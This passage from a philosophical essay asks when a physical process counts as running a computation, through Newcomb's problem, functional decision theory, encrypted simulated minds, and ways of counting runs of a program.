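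Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Her choice can't change what is in B, and taking both boxes always gets her $1,000 more than taking B alone, so she takes both. Under evidential decision theory, she chooses the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. Her expected payoff is $990,000 given that she takes only B and $11,000 given that she takes both, so she takes only B.

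If the predictor works by simulating the agent in full detail, the simulated copy also seems to see two boxes. An agent who can't tell whether she is the original or the copy has a causal reason to take only B. Let *p* be her probability of being the copy, and suppose she wants the original to get the money. If she is the copy, taking only B earns the original $1,000,000. If she is the original, it costs her $1,000. So taking only B is better whenever *p* is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

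*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) rejects this argument for two reasons. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so the agent, who is conscious, knows she isn't the simulation. Second, a self-interested copy would care about itself, not the person outside. A commenter gives a good reply to the first objection. If the agent can use her consciousness to tell herself apart from the simulation, then the simulation lacks something that affects her choice, so it is a poor predictor. The second objection is harder to answer, because a copy that cares only about itself and will stop existing as soon as it chooses has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

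The argument works only if the predictor runs the agent. If the predictor used a proof instead, and a proof does not count as running the agent, then the predictor made no copy, and the agent cannot be one.

### Two systems that compute one function

Functional decision theory leads to the same choice through different reasoning. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically in separate rooms. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Since both twins compute the same function, the agent considers only the two outcomes in which they choose alike, so she cooperates.

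When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours aren't related in this way, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

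In the notation of causal models, the two theories differ in where the agent intervenes:

$$\text{causal: } \underset{a}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V\mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a)\big]\qquad \text{functional: } \underset{a}{\arg\max}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V\mid do(F(x)=a)\big]$$

Here *V* is the payoff, *x* is what the agent has observed, and *F*(*x*) is a variable for the output of her decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is downstream of *F*(*x*) but not of the act.

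To use the second formula, the agent needs a graph that shows what depends on *F*(*x*). Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is given this graph, and they think that working it out from observation may be the largest open problem for their theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) concede that a full version will need a theory of "algorithmic similarity". Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model or notes on scratch paper, so she doesn't have to go through the agent's own steps.

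Like Kosoy and Appel's counterfactuals, the intervention can require supposing something mathematically impossible. Kocurek argues that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for people but may hold for artificial agents. So a program that reasons about its own source code may face this problem.

### MacAskill's calculators

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about which function a system computes. His example is a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator finds the sum and then negates it, but if people in that country put a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two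 calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks no deeper fact determines which algorithm the foreign calculator runs. If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols, and functional decision theory doesn't determine what the agent should do.

He considers answering this with an account of implementation, but most such accounts allow a physical process to run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

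One commenter replies that the calculators are isomorphic, since a fixed rule translates one's display into the other's. If a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" where the agent outputs "two boxes", the agent can still compare what follows from each pair of outputs. A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* proposes that two programs are related in the relevant way if knowing the output of one helps us find the output of the other, whatever notation they use. He imagines twins written in two programming languages that are identical except that upper and lower case are swapped. We can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, so if one twin cooperates, the other does too.

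These replies deal with the minus sign, because both displays would have been different if 2 + 3 had come to 6, whatever the sign means. We may still not know whether to say that the foreign calculator computes the sum or its negative, but none of the agent's decisions depend on the answer. The economy fails the test because, like Putnam's rock, it wouldn't help us find out what the agent does.

The answer is less clear when the predictor's program only resembles the agent's. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* finds no fact that could settle whether the predictor's program would also have had a different output if the agent's had. There may be no theorem connecting the two programs, in which case the agent has to rely on probabilities whose source the theory doesn't specify. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) grants that the theory may be under-defined but claims that well-defined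 variants can do what it was meant to do.

Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, says that, apart from functional decision theory, he needs facts about which computations are running to reason about where he is in the world and to say whether an organism is suffering. He agrees that a satisfactory account of these facts shouldn't make the economy depend on the agent. Giving up functional decision theory therefore wouldn't remove the need for such an account, though this doesn't show that one exists.

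### What the criteria count as a run

By Chalmers's definition, a predictor runs G only if its parts correspond to the parts of G's state and affect one another in the same way. Of the five methods, only the simulation meets this condition. Limiting how much work the mapping may do gives the same result for a program that has no shortcut, because with a lookup table the mapping has to compute the intermediate states, as it did with the roll of paper.

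The bridge transform depends on how the prediction varies with G's output, not on the method of prediction. As before, let a be G's output on 0 and b its output on 1. Suppose G is totally uncertain about a and b, and the hypothesis pairs each behaviour with the prediction it would have led to.

| What the predictor has | Run of G by Chalmers's definition? | What the world must realise |
|---|---|---|
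| Simulation of G on 1 | Yes | b |
| Optimised program, run on 1 | No | b |
| Lookup table for both inputs | No | a and b |
| Proof of what G does on each input | No | a and b |
| Record of G's earlier output on 1 | No | b |
| Record of what other programs did | No | Nothing |

Oddly, the lookup table realises more than the simulation. It also stores G's output on 0, so it realises that output even if nobody looks it up.

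A predictor who makes mistakes realises the output only with some probability. Suppose she writes down G's output on 1 and is right 90% of the time, whichever output G has. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this case, but we can apply their result about total variation distance to it:

$$d_{TV}=\tfrac12\big(|0.9-0.1|+|0.1-0.9|\big)=0.8$$

The upper probability that G's output is unrealised is therefore 0.2. In general, if a predictor has accuracy *q* of at least ½ on each output, this upper probability is 2(1 − *q*). For Newcomb's predictor, it is 0.02.

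The phrase "whichever output G has" is essential. MacAskill points out that a predictor might rely on nationality if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. If 90% of Scots take one box, the predictor can be right about 90% of them by predicting one box for every Scot. But she would make the same prediction whatever a particular Scot's decision procedure returned, so the distance is 0 and his output need not be realised.

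MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so an agent who followed functional decision theory would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the theory was supposed to be motivated by the appeal of taking one. Several commenters answer that taking both boxes is right in these versions, because a Scot will find the million in box B either way and an English person who leaves the $1,000 behind gets nothing. Demski adds that the prediction may still depend a little on the agent's choice. If 10% of Scots take two boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, then supposing that one of them chose differently may mean supposing that the others did too, which would slightly change the statistics the predictor uses.

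MacAskill also objects that we could turn a mere correlation into a predictor by small steps, and at some step the agent's choice would suddenly flip. Suppose box B is more likely to be full by the distance *d<sub>TV</sub>* when the agent's function outputs "one box". Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 × *d<sub>TV</sub>* in expectation and gives up $1,000, so the choice flips at *d<sub>TV</sub>* = 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50.05%. Demski observes that any theory that maximizes expected value has a tipping point like this. The flip is harmless here because the two options have the same expected value at that point.

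### When the agent has to choose

Dependence looks like the right test for choosing between boxes. The agent needs to know how the contents of B vary with her output, and whether the predictor used a simulation or a proof normally doesn't affect her winnings. The exceptions are worlds that respond to the process itself, such as the one with Soares's thermometer.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents also use dependence here, and she told Filan that they behave more or less like functional decision theorists in such problems. An agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent, so it can't fully model the true environment, but Knightian uncertainty lets it reason about that environment anyway.

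The two tests give different results in MacAskill's counterexample. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation predicted Right. The predictor errs once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases and left a note saying that the prediction was Right.

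One commenter would take Left if the predictor had simulated the agent seeing a bomb, because the agent would then almost certainly be the simulation. He would take Right if the predictor had used some other method. His choice therefore depends on whether the prediction ran the agent. Under functional decision theory, the agent takes Left in both cases. Before anyone places a bomb, a disposition to take Left carries a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of death, while a disposition to take Right almost certainly costs $100, so Left is better unless avoiding death is worth more than $10<sup>26</sup> to her.

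MacAskill thinks it is absurd to take a box when one can see a bomb in it. Demski replies that we should judge the choice by the odds before the prediction, much as we judge a bet by the odds before the dice fall. Their disagreement would remain even if they had a perfect account of what depends on the agent's output, because it is about whether she should still count outcomes that she can see did not happen. So the agent needs to know what depends on her output, but she also needs a decision theory that specifies how to use that knowledge.

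### When the prediction might be a person

The question matters ethically because running a person's computation might create someone who can be harmed. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky worried that an AI trying to predict people as accurately as possible might build models so detailed that they were themselves people, and then delete them. He wanted a test that would never clear a computation that was a person, even if it also failed to clear many that weren't. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this kind of harm mind crime. His example was a superintelligence that creates vast numbers of conscious simulations to study human psychology and destroys them afterward.

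Dependence on an agent's output is a poor test of whether a prediction runs that agent. Suppose we treat Alice as a program that receives some terrible news and outputs one bit, which records whether she cries. A friend who knows her well writes "she would cry" on paper. If the friend would have written something else had Alice's output been different, the world realises that output. By Kosoy's criterion, the world then runs Alice on the news, though hardly anyone would think that the note had hurt her.

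Ogren partly answers this by arguing that knowing something about a result need not realise it. In his example, a man who dislikes getting wet and isn't attracted to men can conclude that he wouldn't enjoy being kissed by one in a thunderstorm, without anything running his mind in that situation. If Alice's program outputs the exact state of her brain after the news, the friend's note rules out only the states in which she doesn't cry. This leaves a huge number of possible states, so the output is unrealised. A physicalist AI trying to avoid harming Alice could therefore use rules of thumb to narrow down her reaction without working it out in full.

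This answer depends on what we count as Alice's output. The same note realises all of the one-bit program and very little of the detailed one, and the bridge transform doesn't determine which matters for her welfare. Adding programs for her intermediate brain states would help, but a printed table of all those states would still realise those programs. Kosoy's agents would have to count that table as Alice receiving the news. Most people would probably say that any suffering happened when somebody worked out the entries.

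So for welfare, the process seems to matter more, but a computation that fails the structural criteria may still be a person. If an optimised simulation of Alice skips a few redundant steps, it may no longer implement the original automaton, but it would be reckless to conclude that it isn't a person. An inaccurate simulation may fail to run Alice's program because it runs the program of someone slightly different, who could suffer just as much. Yudkowsky's test would therefore have to rule out every program that is a person, and no list of such programs exists.

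Neither version of the bridge transform gives the reliable negative answers that Yudkowsky's test needs. The original gives no negative answers, and describing the same computer in more detail can reverse the negative answers that the conservative version gives.

The range of questions that a predictor can answer may be a better warning sign. Someone can guess whether Alice would cry without modelling much of her mind. But a table of her replies to every possible message of 125 characters, at eight bits per character, would need 2<sup>1000</sup> entries, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. So a machine that could reliably answer any such message as she would must compute the replies somehow, and it would be hard to show that its computation left out everything that matters about Alice.

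## Does an encrypted computation still count as running?

A machine can run a program on data that it never holds in readable form. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Let Enc encrypt data with a key *k*, let Dec decrypt it, and let Eval apply a program *f* to the encrypted data, or ciphertext. For every program *f* and input *x*, the scheme must satisfy

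$$\mathrm{Dec}_k\big(\mathrm{Eval}(f,\mathrm{Enc}_k(x))\big)=f(x)$$

A hospital could send encrypted records to a rented computer, have it run *f*, and decrypt the result itself. The Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) mentions a proposal to scan encrypted data for illegal content this way, but warns that some claims about the technology are unrealistic.

### Flipping a bit without seeing it

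The simplest example uses a pad, which is a random key as long as the data. To encrypt a bit *x* with a one-bit pad *k*, we store *x* ⊕ *k*, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the toy agent G flips its sensor's reading. The machine flips the stored bit, and we decrypt the result by applying ⊕ *k* again.

| Key | Sensor's reading | Stored bit | Stored bit after the flip | Decrypted output |
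|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is correct in every row, but the machine does the same thing in the first two rows, so nobody can tell from the machine alone whether G's input was 0 or 1. Swapping the labels on G's sensor and lamp is equivalent to using a key of 1.

A pad like this also lets the machine XOR two encrypted bits, because we can decrypt the result with the XOR of their keys. It doesn't work for AND:

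$$(x_1\oplus k_1)(x_2\oplus k_2)=x_1x_2\oplus x_1k_2\oplus k_1x_2\oplus k_1k_2$$

The two middle terms depend on the hidden data, so no fixed key removes them. Every circuit can be built from XOR and AND, so a scheme that handles both can compute any function. Gentry's ciphertexts contain a little random noise, which grows with each operation and would eventually make them unreadable. His solution was to have the machine run the decryption program under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new ciphertext with less noise.

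The program itself is still unencrypted. To hide it too, we can encrypt its text and have the machine run an interpreter on the encrypted text.

Program obfuscation scrambles a program to hide its steps, but keeps its behaviour the same and its output readable. Under one standard definition, no feasible test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same length and behaviour. For example, the version of G that deliberates for 99 steps gives the same answer as a program that only waits for 99 steps. If we add idle instructions until the two are equally long and then scramble both, nobody could feasibly tell which one a machine was running.

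An encrypted computation is a harder test for a criterion than Putnam's rock. The rock did none of the computing, so the mapping that interpreted its states had to contain the program or run it. A machine running an encrypted computation performs far more operations than one running it unencrypted, and a short rule decodes the whole run. But no known feasible procedure finds that rule without the key.

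### Moving the key away

In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson discussed a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker, in which someone runs an encrypted simulation of your brain and hides the only copy of the key. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2017 mailing-list post by Jason Resch, describes how to build such a simulation. We convert a brain simulator into additions and multiplications, replace each with its encrypted counterpart, and give someone an encrypted brain state. That person can compute a year of brain activity and return the result, which we decrypt to get the brain's state a year later.

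In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2025) argues that if ordinary digital minds can be conscious, encrypted ones probably can be too, even if no decryption key exists. She starts with the case where the key is right beside the computer, so encryption is just another software layer. A company might encrypt its simulated workers, hoping to get their work without giving them experiences. But the workers might still write papers about consciousness, and Taylor finds it dubious that this would involve no consciousness.

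She then moves the key away one centimetre at a time, up to a light-year. If the consciousness disappeared at some distance, we could bring the key back after the run and read the results of a conscious computation that had never happened. Finally, she destroys the distant key. She doesn't think a mind can depend on an event a light-year away that it cannot observe. It would also be strange if the mind came back when someone guessed the key.

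Even someone who knew the complete present state of the physical world couldn't feasibly work out what such a mind was experiencing. The mind might know the answer to a puzzle that nobody outside could solve. (Aaronson, in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, relates encrypted brains to an observer who jumps into a black hole to see the answer to a computational problem before dying.) Taylor concludes that there are three possibilities: even reality as a whole doesn't feasibly determine the mind's contents, reality has more computing power than physics, or reality contains information that physics leaves out. She leans towards one of the last two, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

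One reply to the essay compares the encrypted mind to a rainbow. An observer easily sees what the rainbow looks like, though it might be infeasible to calculate its appearance from the state of every particle and field, and nobody concludes from this that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor answers that it isn't clear the calculation is infeasible. But the reply doesn't depend on the calculation being infeasible, because its main point is that physics can determine a fact that no one can feasibly work out. J Bostock similarly sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute.

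Another commenter, Adele Lopez, suggests setting aside the question of consciousness and considering a simulated robot that senses a simulated environment. This case is more relevant to a reasoner looking for its own code.

### Causal structure under encryption

Under Chalmers's definition, the encrypted machine runs the program. In an encrypted version of the three-cell chip, each cell is a memory region that holds a ciphertext of one bit, and the mapping decrypts each region with *k*. If we put any other valid ciphertext of 1 in the first region, the third region will hold a ciphertext of the right bit at the next step. All eight conditionals hold, and the regions are distinct. The key is part of the mapping, not the machine, so it doesn't matter whether a copy of the key exists. Taylor's conclusion about distant keys therefore follows, at least for computation.

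Causal abstraction gives the same result, even if we forbid recoding across regions. We can perform an interchange intervention by copying a ciphertext from a run on a different input. In a public-key scheme, anyone can encrypt a bit with the published key, but only someone with the secret key can decrypt it. We could therefore set G's stored reading to 1 without being able to see what happened next. One of Taylor's commenters suggests that an observer could encrypt a copy of itself with the same public key and examine the hidden mind from the inside, though the copy's findings would be encrypted too.

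Requiring the maps to be linear might only narrowly exclude encryption. In common lattice-based schemes, decryption takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the ciphertext, using the secret key as the weights, and then rounds the result. The sum isn't linear in the ordinary sense because it uses clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around. But the mapping generalises perfectly, since a key found from a few examples would work for every other input.

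Kanai and Ma's stricter relation, intrinsic realization, is harder to apply here. It requires each group of physical states to correspond to a real, causally effective distinction in the system. If a decryption device controls a lamp, whether the lamp lights depends on whether the ciphertext encrypts 0 or 1. Without the device, every ciphertext still has physical effects, but no feasible test of those effects can sort the ciphertexts into the two groups. Whether the distinction is causally effective in that case depends on whether someone must be able to detect its effect.

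### A short mapping that is hard to find

The machine *M* from the discussion of simplicity takes 10,000 bits to write down, and a mapping from an ordinary processor to *M* takes 2,000. Suppose a decryption program adds 3,000 bits and the key adds 256. The mapping is then 5,256 bits long, well under the limit of 10,000. Decrypting the whole memory takes the same number of steps, say ten million, whether *M* has run for a thousand steps or a billion. So the encrypted machine passes both tests. It also differs from Aaronson's waterfall, because it saves anyone with the key most of the work of running *M*.

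This mapping includes the key, so destroying every physical copy of the key doesn't change the mapping's length or the work needed to apply it. But finding the mapping by trying every key would take up to 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. If a criterion required a reasoner to be able to find the mapping, the result would depend on the reasoner as well as the machine, because someone who had the key would say that *M* was running and someone who didn't would have no grounds to say so.

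A commenter asks Taylor whether encrypted minds would bring back the triviality problem, since any string of bits can stand for any mind under some key. That is true if the key is a pad as long as the string, but not if the key is short. If there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, the chance that at least one of them decrypts a random million-bit record to a particular million-bit history is at most about 2<sup>−999,744</sup>. Taylor makes the same point informally, saying that almost all short keys would produce noise.

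*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified version of homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from a particular person's. The one-bit pad is ambiguous in the title's sense, because the same physical run is G on 0 under one key and G on 1 under the other. But a long computation encrypted with a short key is very unlikely to have a second meaningful reading.

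### The bridge transform and a missing key

We can apply Kosoy and Appel's result about total variation distance to encryption, which they don't discuss. Let b be G's output on input 1, and suppose the hypothesis leaves b totally uncertain. The machine stores the ciphertext b ⊕ *k*. The table shows how the physical state depends on b.

| What the physical state includes | State if b is 0 | State if b is 1 | Distance | Upper probability that b is unrealised |
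|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext, fair pad | 0 or 1, ½ each | 0 or 1, ½ each | 0 | 1 |
| Ciphertext, pad is 1 with probability 0.9 | 1 with probability 0.9 | 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ciphertext and fair pad | 00 or 11, ½ each | 01 or 10, ½ each | 1 | 0 |

If the ciphertext was made with a fair pad that exists nowhere in the physical state, its distribution is the same whatever b is, so b need not be realised. If the physical state includes the pad, b must be realised, however far the pad is from the ciphertext, because the transform doesn't depend on distance.

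A physical state that is a complete history includes any pad that was used, even if someone later erased it, because something had to combine the pad with G's reading. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the present may also be enough, since burning a pad only scatters its information into smoke and light. The pad is missing only if the hypothesis leaves it out or if it never existed, as when the machine's memory started out as random bits. In the last case the stored bit has no connection with b, much like the lamp with a dead battery.

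Public-key encryption gives a different result. Suppose the secret key always recovers the right bit. Then no string can be a ciphertext of both 0 and 1 under the same public key, because the secret key would have to decrypt it to both. The public key and the ciphertext therefore determine b. If both are in the physical state, the distance is 1 and b is realised, even if the secret key is lost and nobody can ever decrypt the result. If decryption fails one time in a million, the formula for fallible predictors gives an upper probability of at most two in a million that b is unrealised.

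A short secret key can do the same without a public key. Suppose G's memory holds 1,000 bits, and b determines all of them. We encrypt them with 1,000 random-looking bits, which a program generates from a 256-bit seed. For the two values of b to lead to the same ciphertext, two seeds would have to produce outputs that differ in exactly the right places. There are 2<sup>512</sup> pairs of seeds, and each has a chance of about 2<sup>−1000</sup> of doing this, so almost certainly no pair does, and b is realised. If we had instead tossed a coin 1,000 times and kept no record, b would not have to be realised. No feasible test can distinguish a good generator's output from coin tosses, so the transform gives opposite answers for two machines that nobody could tell apart.

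### Can a distant key matter?

Taylor would object to making b's realisation depend on a pad in another galaxy, because she thinks that whether a mind exists should depend only on what happens locally. But the ciphertext and the pad play symmetrical roles. Each looks like a fair coin toss by itself, and only the two together determine b, so b is a fact about the pair and it isn't strange that we need both to find it. One of Taylor's commenters imagines a quantum version, in which two entangled computers each produce pure noise but someone who brings them together can read off their joint computation. The commenter isn't sure anyone could build these computers, but thinks the example shows that a complete physical description can't be purely local.

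Dependence on a distant pad is also reasonable for G's decisions, because G's choice has consequences if someone might bring the pad back and act on the decrypted output. This dependence is less reasonable for predicting where G will find itself, because the machine did all the computing and the pad might just be a card in a vault. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* accepts this sort of result, since it holds that it doesn't matter where in the universe a computation is instantiated.

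The disagreement with Chalmers is smaller than it looks. If the physical state doesn't include a pad, his definition counts the one-bit machine as running G on 0 under one mapping and G on 1 under another, which is hardly better than saying that b is unrealised. If the program also needs AND, practical schemes normally include a public key or similar material in the machine, which is usually enough to determine the output. Both criteria then count the program as running, whatever happens to the secret key.

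### A limit on what can be detected

We could change the transform's answers by counting only those physical differences that a feasible test can detect. For a single program with two possible outputs, we would replace the total variation distance with

$$d_t=\max_D\;\big|P(D=1\mid b=1)-P(D=1\mid b=0)\big|$$

where *D* is any test that examines the physical state and gives an answer within *t* steps. With no limit on *t*, this is the same as the total variation distance. With a realistic limit, the distance is close to 0 for a ciphertext whose secret key has burned, and 1 if the key is still in a drawer that the test can search. The seed and the coin tosses now get the same answer, as they should.

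But if the physical state is a complete history, the test can read the key from the moment someone generated it, so burning the key later makes no difference. We also have to choose the test before drawing the key. Otherwise, some short test would contain the key's 256 bits, and every encrypted output would count as detectable.

The bounded version would also lose the property that made a blurry photograph of G's lamp irrelevant. Suppose a description contains the public key and the ciphertext, and we add a lamp that shows the decrypted bit b. The key and ciphertext already determine b, so the lamp changes nothing under the original transform. Under the bounded version, adding the lamp changes b from almost entirely undetectable to fully realised.

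A copy of G on an encrypted machine would also be wrong about its own situation if G ignores every world where no feasible test can detect its output. The copy would receive the same percepts as on an ordinary chip, but it would be certain that it isn't in one of those worlds. In a comment on *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, Taylor says we can imagine receiving evidence that we are inside an encrypted simulation. This copy of G could receive that evidence and would have to dismiss it.

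## Can instances of a computation be counted, or run to a degree?

Suppose a world runs the toy agent G twice on the same input, once on an ordinary chip and once on an encrypted machine. If G receives that input and tries to work out which machine it is probably on, it needs to know how many runs there are and how much weight to give each one. Most criteria for implementation only determine whether there is a run at all.

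People can easily confuse the number of runs with the probability that a run exists or with the accuracy of a run. If someone says that a world contains "half a run" of G, they could mean that a coin toss decides whether the chip is switched on, so a run exists with probability ½. They could also mean that the chip gets only half of G's transitions right, or that a perfect run exists but counts half as much as another one.

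### Cutting a thick processor in two

Suppose a processor's wires are twice as wide as they need to be, and someone slides an insulating sheet down the middle of every wire and component. Each half still works as a processor, and both receive the same signals, so they stay in step. The sheet doesn't change the value of any bit. One processor has become two, but it's hard to say when the second one appeared.

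Yudkowsky told a story in 2008 about aliens called Ebborians, whose brains are flat, paper-like sheets that conduct electricity. An Ebborian reproduces by splitting its brain along its thickness into two thinner sheets, and it stays conscious throughout. One experience seems to become two without any interruption at which the change could happen.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two separate brains in identical states produce two experiences (duplication) or only one (unification). He argues for duplication. The answer affects whether it would be wrong to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under unification, the copy wouldn't increase the amount of pain, so there would seem to be no moral objection to making it. A supporter of unification could accept this, but few people would find it comfortable.

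*Quantity of experience* also argues that the number of identical experiences can be fractional when a computer has unreliable components or does only part of its work in parallel. The thick processor might then go from one experience to two through intermediate values such as 1.1 and 1.2. Similarly, in thought experiments where someone replaces a brain's neurons one at a time, the amount of an experience could change while its character stayed the same.

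It may be hard to choose the fraction, because the count depends on what we treat as program and what as data. Suppose G's three-cell chip, with its cells for the reading, the setting and the lamp, is double width, and the sheet has divided the reading and lamp cells but not the setting cell. The two halves can now receive different readings and light different lamps, but any change to the setting affects both. If we treat the setting as data, part of G's changing state, the halves are not yet fully separate. If we treat it as part of the program, they are as separate as two people's sessions on a server that holds one copy of the software.

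### Counting mappings

Mallah shows that if we treat each mapping from physical states to computational states as a run, we can count one run many times. Suppose a machine's switches can take any whole-number value from −*n* to *n*, but the machine only uses −*s* and *s*, which stand for the two values of a bit. A mapping can be defined for some magnitudes and not others. Any set of magnitudes that includes *s* gives a valid mapping, and there are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> such sets. With *n* = 11, one run would count as 1,024. The count depends on the range of the switches, so one being with large switches could count as a whole population.

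His solution is to count the largest possible set of mappings that are independent of one another. In one version of the rule, we must be able to start each run in any state, whatever states we choose for the others. The 1,024 mappings all use the same switches, so they count as one run. The thick processor also counts as one run until we divide it, because a voltage on one half spreads to the other. Once the sheet is fully in place, there are two runs. For classical computers, the count is typically proportional to the number of machines, whatever hardware they use.

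Repetition causes more trouble. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. Mallah wants to say it has run "A leads to B" twice. But we can't change the first A without changing the second, so under the rule there is only one run. He considers adding another rule to get two, accepting that repetition adds nothing, or even counting four, but doesn't settle the question.

### Getting quantum probabilities from a count

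Mallah wants to use his count to explain the Born rule. In the many-worlds interpretation, each branch has a size called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of seeing an outcome is the square of its branch's amplitude. If two branches have squared amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1, we see the first outcome 90% of the time. But if each branch contains one observer, counting observers gives each outcome a probability of 50%.

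Mallah defines the probability of an observation as the number of runs that have it, divided by the number of runs in the relevant group. If the number of available quantum states is finite, his count seems not to depend on amplitude, so it gives the wrong answer. If the number of runs is infinite, we need a rule for comparing infinities. He suggests dividing each branch into pieces of equal squared amplitude and letting the pieces shrink. For example, if two branches have squared amplitudes of 0.9 and 0.1, pieces of 0.001 divide them into 900 and 100 pieces, so the first outcome has a probability of 90%.

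He admits that someone could accuse him of choosing equal pieces because they give the Born rule. He thinks the calculation shows at most that counting is compatible with the rule, not that counting implies it.

He also tries to derive the rule from noise. Suppose other branches, or something left over from the early universe, fill the space of possible configurations with faint waves. A run has to stand out from this noise. A signal from a branch of amplitude *A* grows in proportion to the volume *V* that we collect it from, while random noise of strength *n* grows only as the square root of *V*:

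$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\propto\frac{A\,V}{n\sqrt{V}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad V_{\min}\propto\frac{n^2}{A^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\text{number of runs}\propto\frac{A^2}{n^2}$$

This gives the Born rule if the noise is equally strong everywhere, and the wrong probabilities otherwise. Suppose someone launches a rocket only after seeing the second outcome. Few other branches contain the rocket, so this branch may have less noise and therefore more runs. Launching the rocket would then make the outcome that triggers it more likely. The last row of the table assumes that the noise in the second branch is half as strong.

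| What we count | First branch | Second branch | Probability of first outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observer per branch | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Pieces of equal size | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Runs above uniform noise | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Runs above noise, with a rocket in the second branch | 9 | 4 | 69% |

Mallah calls this the Rocket Problem. Laboratory tests rarely have such large side effects, so he thinks experiments may not have ruled out the deviation. Still, he tentatively concludes that noise from other branches won't give the Born rule. Noise from the universe's initial conditions could be more uniform, but this idea relies on unknown physics, and the noise might produce many stray observers.

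A count also has to stay roughly constant over time. Mallah, writing in 2007, points out that if the number of runs doubled whenever the universe branched, a person in 2017 would count for vastly more than a similar person in 2007. He would then have been extremely unlikely to find himself in 2007.

### Copies that are easier to find

UDASSA gives each copy a weight that depends on how many bits a program needs to find it. Suppose a world contains one copy of G next to a famous landmark and others in ordinary places. The bits that describe the world's physics are the same for every copy, so they cancel out when we compare the copies' weights.

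| Copies of G | Bits to locate each copy | Relative total weight |
|---|---|---|
| One beside the landmark | 20 | 1,024 |
| One in an ordinary place | 30 | 1 |
| A thousand in ordinary places | 30 | 1,000 |

If there is one copy of each kind, G should be 99.9% sure it is beside the landmark. Even with a thousand ordinary copies, the probability is 51%. Someone could therefore raise an ordinary copy's weight by building a monument next to it, without touching the computer. This is hard to accept if the weight is supposed to measure how much experience there is.

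*Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* applies this kind of weighting to a computer two atoms thick. Splitting the computer doubles the number of copies, but specifying one of them now takes more bits. If it takes one extra bit, the effects cancel exactly:

$$2\times 2^{-(c+1)}=2^{-c}$$

Here *c* is the number of bits needed to find the thick computer. The essay accepts that the hardware now matters. By the same arithmetic, a computer two atoms thick should count twice as much as a computer one atom thick.

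However, this depends on how the program finds the computer. If it uses coordinates, a thicker wire covers more of them, so more programs will find it. If it looks for "the computer beside the landmark", the extra layer of atoms doesn't help. The shortest programs contribute most to the weight, and it isn't obvious which method they would use.

### Partial and unreliable runs

How fully a machine implements a program is a separate matter, and causal abstraction gives a natural way to measure it. The definition that Geiger and colleagues use requires the physical system and the program to agree after every intervention *i* that the mapping covers. We can relax this by measuring how often they agree:

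$$A=\sum_i w(i)\;P\Big[\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})\Big]$$

As before, *L* is the physical system, *H* is the program, and τ translates states of *L* into states of *H*. The weights *w*(*i*) add up to 1, and the probability *P* allows for random errors in the hardware. If the score *A* is 1, *L* and *H* agree on every intervention with a positive weight.

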